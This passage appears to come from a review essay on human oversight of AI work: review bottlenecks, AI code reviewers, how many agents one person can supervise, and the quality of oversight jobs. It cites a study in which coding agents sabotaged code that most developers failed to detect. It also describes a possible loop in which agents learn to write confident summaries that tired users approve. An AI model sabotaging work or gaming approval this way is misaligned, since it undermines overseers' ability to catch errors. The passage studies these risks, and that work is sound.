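AI may not explain the whole increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. To allow for this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of other developers at the company in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, with no limit on spending for AI tools and many new projects. In code repositories from before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could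 be due to chance.

The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting changes into smaller ones to meet the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The study couldn't measure how useful the added code was.

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The table shows how review changed.

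| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without human review rose roughly ninefold.

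The share of pull requests that people approved without comment stayed the same, but the typical reviewer gave about twice as many of these approvals as before. The same reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month, so most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. Reviewers who approve twice as many changes probably spend less time on each, though some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing to object to.

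Careful review didn't get faster. Before the surge, 90% of merged pull requests with a human comment were finished within about 63 hours. This time rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall waiting times fell because more changes skipped this kind of review.

Other developers, by contrast, have moved toward more review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The share of AI agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual rate for code written by people. However, for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets less independent review than other code unless that developer counts as an independent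 reviewer, in which case it gets more.

### Less human review and flat reverts

At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) a merged change stayed flat or fell slightly while human review declined.

He et al. also checked whether AI-written code led to more repairs. In the week after merging it, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after merging other code. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so the extra fixes seem to reflect more work in general rather than repairs of the AI's mistakes.

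These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They don't show that less human review was harmless, because the revert rate depends on both how many bugs get through and what share of them developers notice and revert. If twice as many bugs got through but developers reverted half as large a share, the rate would stay the same. That share may fall when fewer people read the code.

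Developers can also patch a bug without reverting the change that caused it. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. It is unclear from the study whether those fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. Security holes and hard-to-maintain code can also take longer to cause problems than the months the study covered.

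Reverts could also have stayed flat because the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or because the human reviews the company dropped had rarely caught much. To find out, a company could have a careful human reviewer check a random sample of the changes that only an AI had reviewed, and count the serious bugs. It could also plant errors, as in the training method described earlier, and compare how many the human and AI reviewers catch.

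### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools' effect on output was smaller at each step towards finished software. With autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents combined, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases (packaged versions that users can install).

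Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as reviewing or deciding what belongs together. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work. They also estimate that 1% more input from the previous stage raises a stage's output by about 0.75% (θ = 0.75). If the human work at a stage stays the same, even an unlimited supply from the stage before can multiply its output by no more than

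(1 − θ)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1)) = 0.25^(−1/3) ≈ 1.59

Unlimited code would therefore raise output at the next stage by at most 59%. The estimates come from autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Agents did better, raising lines of code by 741% and files changed by 187%, because they also do some of the work at later stages. So the bottleneck can move closer to the finished product as AI improves.

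Demirer and colleagues didn't measure how long developers spent on review, so we can't tell how much of the lost gain came from checking and how much from design, coordination or decisions about what to release. Each release may also contain more than it used to. Faster checking would not remove every limit. The number of new apps in online marketplaces rose, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not.

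### Workers' own estimates

The Work AI Index, from the software company Glean, surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who work mostly on computers. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports that they estimated AI saved them about 11 hours a week but that they spent 6.4 hours making it usable. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* attributes most of that time to three tasks: giving the AI context (2.3 hours), supervising its output (2.2 hours) and debugging its mistakes (1.7 hours), which workers found especially tiring. Checking and fixing together took about 3.9 hours.

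It is unclear whether workers had already subtracted the 6.4 hours spent making the AI usable when they reported saving 11 hours. If they had not, their net saving was 4.6 hours, and 58% of the apparent saving was lost. If they had, the saving before subtraction was 17.4 hours, and 37% of it was lost. Glean treats the 11 hours as the figure before subtraction, since it writes that more than half of that time "comes back in another form." But a worker asked "how much time does AI save you?" might well give a net answer.

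Both numbers are also workers' own estimates, and it is hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI. Glean has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software that gives AI systems access to a company's information, and it blames the lost time largely on AI that lacks this information. The survey is useful evidence that checking takes a noticeable part of the week, but the exact share is uncertain.

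Glean acknowledges that some of this time is responsible use of AI. In the same survey, 41% of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-generated work that they couldn't explain if asked. Like Lijo's second analyst, these workers may report a large saving partly because they skipped checking. Only 13% of all workers said AI had significantly improved their organisation's performance. Unchecked work and review queues could be part of the reason, but the survey doesn't establish the cause.

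### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the idea of a review bottleneck to the whole economy. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

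A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to find out whether a start-up was a good choice. Experienced people can judge sooner, but their wages are higher. If twice the experience halves the time a check takes but triples the wage, the check costs 1.5 times as much.

A firm can safely give a task to AI if the AI is cheaper than a person and the firm can afford to verify the work. When the AI is cheap but verification is too expensive, Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use the AI anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm. They expect this to become more common because AI is getting cheaper faster than people are getting better at checking its work.

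This is a theory rather than a measurement, and like the model by Demirer and colleagues, it assumes that unverified AI work adds nothing to useful output. That assumption is too strong for many tasks. In Lijo's example, checking isn't worth the time once the error rate falls below 0.85%, and in the fact-checking study, the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were better when it worked alone than when people made every decision. A shortage of human verification matters only where a human check improves the result enough to justify the time it takes.

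The obvious objection to the theory is that machines can do the checking too. Catalini and colleagues reply partly by defining verification as the checking that still needs a person. Once a machine can perform a check, such as running a unit test (a short program that tests a piece of code), they count it as ordinary production. By this definition, verification always needs a person, no matter how much of today's checking goes to machines. They also warn that an AI that checks another AI may miss the same errors.

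### Automated review

Tests of AI code reviewers give some idea of how much human checking AI could replace. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that someone later found and fixed. They gave the changes to AI agents without telling them there was a bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. A review with the newer model cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

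Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge. That share results from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't show how many bugs reviewers typically catch. The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Out of 100 such bugs, the agent alone would therefore find about 72, and human reviewers would add about 10 that it missed, for a total of about 82.

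The test gives little evidence about false alarms, because it counted only whether the agent found the known bug. The best agent made about six comments per review, and somebody has to work out which of the comments not about that bug are worth acting on. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from one large company, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the system. Many of the changes date from before coding agents existed, so the test can't show whether an AI reviewer tends to miss the kinds of bug that a similar AI writes.

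AI review may save little time if a person still reads everything. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor problems, but not of serious ones, and were no faster. AI review saves time mainly when it replaces human review, but then nobody is there to catch what the AI misses.

An AI reviewer can also put too much trust in the AI it checks. Lijo had one model check briefs that another AI had drafted, each with nine figures from company filings. When the instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When they gave a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This was a small experiment with one model, but it suggests that an AI reviewer, like a human one, needs accurate information about what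 it is checking.

Before an organisation stops human review, it needs evidence that few errors will get through, and collecting that evidence takes human time. Lijo calculates that people would have to audit about 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 error-free drafts.

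## How many AI agents can one person supervise?

While one AI agent works, its overseer can start or check another. Research on robot operators offers a simple estimate of how many agents a person can keep busy this way. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call it fan-out:

fan-out = N ÷ I + 1

N is how many minutes a robot works acceptably well without attention, and I is how many minutes of attention it then needs. If N is 20 and I is 5, the operator can attend to four other robots while the first one works, so the fan-out is five. If I is 10, the fan-out is three.

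Attention is hard to measure directly because much of it is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how long robots stay active and how many one person can run, then calculate attention from those two figures. By the same reasoning, a developer who can keep three agents busy for 20 minutes at a time must be giving each one about 10 minutes of attention per run.

A longer unattended run doesn't always let one person supervise more agents. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time, but only if the operator first writes its instructions in formal logic. Writing them could take so long that the fan-out falls. Detailed plans for coding agents involve a similar trade-off. *The Work Behind Delegation* looked at developers' online discussions and found that some people put most of their effort into planning, some saved repeated guidance for later tasks,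 and some had other agents do part of the supervision.

### What the formula leaves out

Each time a person turns to another agent, they have to remember what it was doing. If that takes 2 minutes, I rises from 5 to 7 minutes and the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.9. Olsen and Goodrich expected I to grow as an operator adds robots, because there is more to remember, so each extra robot would add less than the one before.

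The formula also assumes that agents never need help at the same time. Suppose a person supervises five agents that each run for an average of 20 minutes and then need an average of 5 minutes of attention, with both times varying at random. In a standard queueing model, on average about 3.2 agents are running, 0.8 are getting attention and one is waiting. The person handles 9.6 requests an hour instead of 12 and is idle a fifth of the time, although agents queue at other times.

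Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, add that the fan-out formula ignores false alarms, which use up the operator's attention. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long the operator thinks it can. Operators check on a robot too early if they trust it too little and leave it stuck if they trust it too much. In their experiment, the two most common versions of the formula overestimated how many robots people could handle.

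For oversight, the biggest omission is the quality of the check. A person can raise their fan-out by checking less carefully. Suppose agents get 10% of tasks wrong, and a 10-minute check catches 60% of the errors but a 5-minute check catches only 30%. With three agents and 10-minute checks, the person finishes 6 tasks an hour and misses 0.24 errors. With five agents and 5-minute checks, they finish 12 tasks an hour and miss 0.84 errors. Output doubles, but the person misses 3.5 times as many errors an hour.

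### How many agents developers run

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people in their own research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and most ran between two and four. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, apart from one person who sent small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions. Someone who ran five or six was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine." These were experienced users, so the typical developer probably manages fewer. In a survey covered in the next section, workers reported lower productivity once they used more than three AI tools.

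Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write code five to seven times as fast as people can read it. The code an agent writes in one minute therefore takes a person at least five minutes to read, which limits fan-out to 1.2. A developer who keeps three agents busy can't be reading everything they write, unless the agents spend most of their time on tasks that produce little to read, such as running tests. The reading may also fall to a colleague, as it did at the software company where each reviewer's load doubled.

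The developers often failed to notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention, and 16 developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they completed tasks 63% faster and supervised one more agent at peak. However, they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents, and they still had to judge the agents' work.

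### Approving each step or watching the run

An overseer can approve every action ("in the loop") or let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong ("on the loop").

Switching between agents reduces fan-out much more when a person must approve every action. If an agent works for a minute between requests for permission and each request takes 10 seconds to read, the fan-out is seven. If the person also needs 20 seconds to recall what that agent is doing, it drops to three. For an agent that runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the same 20 seconds lowers the fan-out only from 5 to about 4.8. A person who approves single steps for many agents can therefore give little thought to the context, which is close to rubber-stamping.

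Instead of approving each action, a person can approve the agent's plan, though this works only if the agent follows it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated permission requests. The company's coding agent, Claude Code, can show its whole plan for the user to edit and approve before it starts, and the user can still interrupt later.

Another approach is to have software screen the agents' actions. The coding tool Cursor has an automatic reviewer that blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and sends the agent the reason, so it can try something safer. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. These figures indicate how much attention the reviewer saves, but not how many harmful actions it lets through.

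The largest set of data on how people choose between approving and watching comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

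Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by monitoring their actions instead of approving each one. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The two figures are also separate averages, so they don't show that people interrupt more in sessions they set to run without approval.

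Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, so an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that someone caught an error. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product and used its own model to classify the sessions. Usage data also can't show how many errors people missed.

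In a more direct test that Long and colleagues cite, more than 100 developers worked with coding agents that sabotaged the code, and 94% failed to detect it. Even when a monitor displayed a warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. Deliberate sabotage may be harder to spot than an ordinary bug, but many of these developers had barely reviewed the code.

### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also ask for help, which spares the overseer from watching for trouble. According to Anthropic's summary of its findings, on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation.

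These questions help only with problems the agent recognises, so someone still has to check a sample of the runs in which it asked nothing.

Most turns were also too short for anyone to supervise many agents at once, with a median of about 45 seconds. If the user then takes 45 seconds to read the result and reply, the fan-out is two. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and current agents may run longer.

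Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has newer figures, from about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about 10 agent actions on average, with about 12 for people who knew the subject well and 5 for novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. The number of agents a person can supervise therefore probably depends on how well they know the subject, and someone with five agents on five unfamiliar topics may do worse than the formula predicts. The figures are again based on a model's judgements of transcripts, and Anthropic did not measure what happened to the work afterwards.

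Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but one of its findings supports it. Only 0.8% of the actions it sampled across its customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. A rule that required approval only for irreversible actions would therefore interrupt the overseer about once every 100 actions, provided that someone can identify those actions in advance.

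### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are much less confident that people can remain effective when they move from approving to monitoring. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." Agents produce more than a person can follow, and repeated requests for approval lead people to stop paying attention. Skills also fade with disuse, as Bainbridge warned.

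Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Users would then have even less reason to look closely.

They propose six groups of changes:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation |
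| Decision design | The agent works within set limits, and the overseer reviews related changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The employer plants errors and watches for faster reviews with no change in approvals |
| Training and exercises | Overseers regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks |
| Role design | Overseers have the right expertise, gain nothing from approving, and have no output targets that discourage scrutiny |

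Some of these changes would reduce the number of agents a person can supervise. If recording a view first takes 5 extra minutes, I rises from 5 to 10 and the fan-out falls from five to three. The extra time may not be worthwhile, because the heart-sound experiment showed that judging first doesn't reliably protect people from a failing AI. Reviewing related changes together raises the fan-out, because the agent can work longer between checks. Mitchell and colleagues and Anthropic largely agree on this point. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff.

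One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. This difference explains why agents are harder to oversee, but people may still learn to do it.

In response to another objection, they argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem, because explanations don't help an overseer who is too tired to read them and no interface can make up for sessions that are too long.

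The paper reviews existing evidence and makes an argument, but it doesn't report an experiment. Much of its evidence comes from other uses of automation and AI, such as essay writing, or from developers' own accounts. It cites no study that followed the same overseers of agents over time and found that they caught fewer errors. Anthropic's data can't show whether this happens either, because people could approve more actions automatically as they gain skill or as they tire. A company could test this by planting the same errors in the work that new and experienced overseers review, comparing the share each group catches, and repeating the test with the same people months later.

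### Remote staff for robotaxis

Companies that run driverless cars have more practice at having a few people support many machines. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per person, though fewer vehicles are on the road at any moment. Waymo treated its actual ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential in its letter to US Senator Edward Markey.

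Staff time per trip is a better measure. Keeping seventy people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 staff hours a week, and Waymo provides about 400,000 paid trips in that time. This comes to about 1.8 minutes of remote staff time per trip, including time spent waiting for requests.

Waymo can use so few people partly because they answer questions from the cars instead of watching them. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question, and whoever is free and qualified answers within seconds. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and usually resolves the problem before the answer arrives. A coding agent's question is harder to give to whoever is free, because answering it may require knowing the project. Somebody also has to check the agent's finished work, which isn't necessary after a taxi trip.

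Regulators can also set the ratio. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule.

It is hard to judge how much these cars depend on people. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies also said their cars would reject unsafe advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

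In their letters, the companies also describe how they protect their staff's attention. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, adds staff or makes fewer robotaxis available. An employer using coding agents could likewise hold back new tasks whenever finished work has waited too long for review.

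## Does overseeing AI make a good job?

Breaks and limits on workload can make oversight tolerable, but good work in the SMART model also has to be stimulating, allow mastery and autonomy, and involve contact with others. Few studies have assessed oversight jobs against these criteria, and most are small. They suggest that a little oversight can be dull and a lot of it exhausting, but that people may welcome it when it replaces work they disliked more.

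### Checking an AI's marks

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas and colleagues held four workshops, each with three people who had experience grading in computer science or psychology. An AI had already marked 82 answers, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its marks, about 15 seconds per answer.

Most of the graders began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They did this partly out of habit, since the answers looked just like the exams they used to grade, and partly because they felt responsible for any error that got through. Some would have finished the job in their free time. Comparing marks added a step to their old job, and they found the work inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless, bored or tired.

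The errors people looked for also affected how they felt. One participant checked answers with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI had failed unfairly, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. But if every overseer chose the more pleasant strategy, nobody would correct marks that were too high.

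In a second session, the participants sketched their ideal interface on paper. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with the SMART model in a list of twelve points for designers to consider:

| Part of the model | Points to consider | Examples from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; a contribution that matters to the overseer | A separate area for students close to the pass mark |
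| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's own role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each type of exercise |
| Autonomous | Choice of when to work; choice of how to work | Tools to sort and group answers |
| Relational | Contact with other overseers, with the people affected and with the AI | A page for sharing odd answers with colleagues |
| Tolerable | A manageable load; a clear split between the overseer's tasks and the AI's | A button that asks the AI to mark an answer again |

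Some of these points conflict. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers because it would tempt people to grade everything again. This gave overseers less freedom but made their role clearer. Another group wanted a cartoon penguin that danced when a student's answer was good. Faas and colleagues warn that giving the AI a friendly face may make the work less lonely but also make overseers less critical of the AI.

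The list is a reasonable starting point, but it comes from 12 people, a 20-minute task and a general theory of work. Since the interfaces existed only on paper, the workshops couldn't show whether any of these features would improve the job.

### Three months with a learning assistant

In a later study, Faas and colleagues tried several of the ideas in a real job. The participants were eight tutors who taught tutorials and graded exercises for a university statistics course. The course's 159 students discussed exercises with an AI learning assistant, and the tutors also had to read anonymised logs of these conversations and write down what the assistant should have done differently. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week, so they could skip most of the 2,493 interactions students had with the assistant during the course.

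One researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings for twelve weeks. The tutors also filled in four questionnaires and discussed the task in two workshops, one after six weeks and one after twelve.

Tutors called the reading boring, tedious and tiring. But one described correcting the assistant's misbehaviour as "a dopamine hit," and others picked up ideas for helping students themselves. Another tutor felt that overseeing the assistant wasn't a tutor's job at all, because tutors are there to help students. Over the weeks, the oversight task came up less and less in the meetings.

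The tutors also didn't know whether their comments had any effect, or exactly what the assistant was supposed to do, such as how much a hint should give away when a student is stuck. One tutor realised that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Practice didn't resolve this uncertainty. Between week 5 and week 9, only one of the eight tutors reported a growing sense of mastery, and some reported a declining one.

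Oversight fell furthest below the rest of the tutors' job on one part of the model, contact with other people. Tutors read students' questions but couldn't talk to the students who asked them. Few tutors complained about this at first, perhaps because they met students every week in tutorials. Someone who only reviewed conversations would probably mind more.

The tutors were happier with their freedom to work in their own way, and they found the workload manageable. But one said the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", and another wondered whether anyone would use their reviews to improve the assistant. Faas and colleagues conclude that how tolerable the task felt depended more on whether it seemed worthwhile than on how long it took.

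### Six changes and how the tutors responded

In week 9, Faas and colleagues added five features to the interface and changed the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' comments so far.

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations, for example by length | Seven of the eight valued the control, and the work became less monotonous |
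| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation for the others to discuss | They valued the sense of community and wanted to include students |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own reviews | Useful, but too infrequent |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors send a student a message | Good for correcting a specific mistake, but students couldn't reply |
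| New instructions for the assistant | Told it to explain less and give away less in its hints | Made the purpose of reviewing clearer, but tutors wanted this to happen continuously |

The filter and peer sharing were the most popular. Tutors had already been sharing anonymised conversations in private chats, so peer sharing gave them an official place to do it.

After the changes, mastery ratings rose for seven of the eight tutors. This is encouraging, but all six changes were made at once and there was no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell which of them helped or whether the tutors would have felt more competent by then anyway. The tutors also had only about three weeks with the new version. Most importantly, the researchers didn't measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes, so the study is evidence that a better interface can make oversight more agreeable,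 but not that it makes it more effective.

### When corrections don't reach the system

The six changes did not resolve the tutors' biggest complaint, which was that they couldn't see what their corrections achieved. This was mostly because the corrections achieved very little, with the tutors' comments changing the assistant only once in three months.

Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can make up for this. A screen can show overseers the effect of a correction only if the correction has one. Their evidence comes from a single course, with no comparison group of tutors whose comments went straight into the system. But the argument hardly needs an experiment, since a display that made tutors feel influential when they weren't would mislead them.

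The lecturer held the comments back for a good reason, to check their quality before they affected what students saw. This protected the students but made the tutors' work feel pointless, so safety and job quality conflicted here. A lecturer in this position could at least review the comments every week and tell the tutors which ones would change the assistant.

Faas and colleagues make a similar point about the unclear goal. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but somebody has to decide how the assistant should behave. Until someone does, nobody can calculate the tutors' hit rate either, because it isn't clear what counts as an error.

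### Measuring an overseer's job

The questionnaire from this study is one of the few tools for measuring an overseer's job. It has 14 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5:

- Stimulating: the task takes a lot of thinking, poses problems with no obvious right answer, and needs a variety of skills.
- Mastery: the task and the team both show me how well I am doing, and my goals are clear.
- Autonomous: I can decide on the order of the work, make many decisions myself, and choose how to do it.
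- Relational: my work affects other people's lives, and I get to know others through it.
- Tolerable (with the scores reversed): I am under constant pressure, I do things that one person accepts and another doesn't, and the work interferes with my home life.

The tutors answered once about their tutoring job and again about the oversight task. An employer can question workers the same way to see whether a problem comes from the oversight or from the rest of the job.

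However, the statements don't capture some of what the tutors said. Tutors called the oversight boring, but their ratings for stimulation showed no clear difference between oversight and tutoring. Deciding whether a hint gave away too much takes thought and has no obvious right answer, but it can be dull when the next conversation raises the same question. It would help to ask about boredom directly, as the researchers did with the train drivers at the automated mine.

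There is a similar gap for the relational statements. The tutors liked peer sharing, but only one rated the task as more relational after the changes, and some rated it as less relational. Faas and colleagues suggest that a little contact made tutors more aware of how little they had. Another possible reason is that one of the two statements is about effects on other people's lives, which peer sharing doesn't change.

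### The strain of heavy oversight

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, studied people whose use of AI was much heavier than five conversations a week. The team, from the Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. The CHRO Association adds that oversight was the most mentally taxing way of using AI.

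The researchers also asked workers how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that AI tools had increased their productivity. According to Isarta's *Brain Fry*, the average was 3.3 for people who used one tool, 3.8 for two, 4.1 for three and 3.7 for four or more. People with four or more tools still gave a higher rating than people with one, and nobody measured their output, so Rogelberg's claim that productivity "plummeted" after the third tool is too strong. The number of tools is also a poor guide to the amount of oversight, since one coding tool can run several agents.

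The survey also found that workers who used AI to take over routine and repetitive tasks reported less burnout, a chronic state of exhaustion and negative feelings about work. But they did not report less mental fatigue. This may be because people like their work better over the months when AI takes the tedious tasks, but spend more of each day on the demanding tasks that remain.

In answer to a separate question, 14% of the AI users said they had experienced "brain fry". The question, quoted in Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), asked whether using or overseeing AI tools too much had ever tired their minds beyond what they could handle. Someone who was tired at work therefore had to decide whether AI was the cause. Because the question said "ever", a yes could also mean anything from one bad afternoon to months of exhaustion.

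Of those who said yes, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others. They also reported making more mistakes, both minor and serious, according to Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*. That would matter for safety if tired overseers miss more errors, but self-reports are weak evidence because overseers usually don't know about the errors they miss.

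A one-time survey can't show what causes what. Heavy oversight may tire people, but people who are already tired may also find the same amount of oversight more demanding. Companies may assign the most oversight work to staff who were under pressure before AI arrived. The type of job also matters, since marketing staff reported brain fry most often and legal staff rarely did. Because each person rated both their oversight and their fatigue in one sitting, a bad mood could have made both answers more negative. Rogelberg writes that brain fry decreased where managers provided training and support, but a one-time survey can show only that workers with more support reported less of it.

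Following the same people over time gives better evidence. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person technology firm, in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that AI tools increased employees' workload, which led to more burnout. That fits the survey, but the study covered only one firm, and not all of the extra work was oversight.

### Better and worse jobs

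Whether people like overseeing AI also depends on what they did before. Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more than 20 companies, mostly large and well established, between 2023 and 2025 for *Humans in the Loop*. In many of them, professionals were doing less of a task themselves and checking more of AI's work. Armstrong and Shah point out that jobs overseeing automated systems already vary widely. People who run nuclear plants have interesting, well-paid work, while those who mind automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers struggle to fill their jobs.

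The most promising cases come from hospitals. Doctors at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Massachusetts, were spending their evenings on patient records and messages, which they called "pajama time". The network tried one AI tool that drafts replies to patients and another that turns a recording of a visit into a medical note. The doctor checks and edits each draft. Nurses at a second hospital system often got home late because shift handovers were slow, so the hospital had AI summarise patients' notes.

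In each case, a short check replaced a longer task that staff were glad to lose, and the rest of the job was still caring for patients. The note-writing and handover tools both went into wider use. But Armstrong and Shah mainly describe what the tools were for and whether their use spread. They don't report how satisfied doctors and nurses were before and after the tools were introduced, or how many errors the checks missed.

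In other cases, AI replaced a part of the job that people might miss. To answer a client's request for a proposal, staff at an investment firm had to ask experts across the company for contributions. AI can write a first draft from old documents, and one person then checks the draft. This saves the experts' time but makes a shared project solitary. One financial organisation told Armstrong and Shah it was worried that teams were collaborating less as they used more AI.

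Most of the interviewees were managers, who may not know how a job feels to the person doing it. Google's Digital Future Initiative helped fund the study. The study is good evidence that companies use the same technology in very different ways, but weak evidence about how workers' lives have changed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues spoke to 17 software developers who oversee AI, and the first section describes their routines. These developers also plan the work and decide on the design, so their jobs are more varied than the approval-only job that scored 16 in the invented example.

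Developers lose familiarity with code that an agent writes. One spent a long time working out where to make a very small change, something like a font size, because the agent had written everything. Another compared reading an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as a shift from craftsman to "developer-manager".

Agents also let people take on work they couldn't have done before. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. That may well make a job more interesting, but it makes people less able to check the agent's work. The developer had read every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go code. Another said they usually had to trust the model when it used a library they didn't know. An employer who wants to offer this variety safely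 needs a second reviewer who knows the language.

The interviews took place in the summer of 2025 and didn't measure job quality. The participants were frequent users of agents, mostly at companies with generous budgets, so developers who dislike agents or are forced to use them were probably missing.

### What an employer can change

Employers control most of the conditions these overseers complained about, but only some of the possible changes have been tried in workplaces. None of these studies randomly assigned overseers to different versions of the job.

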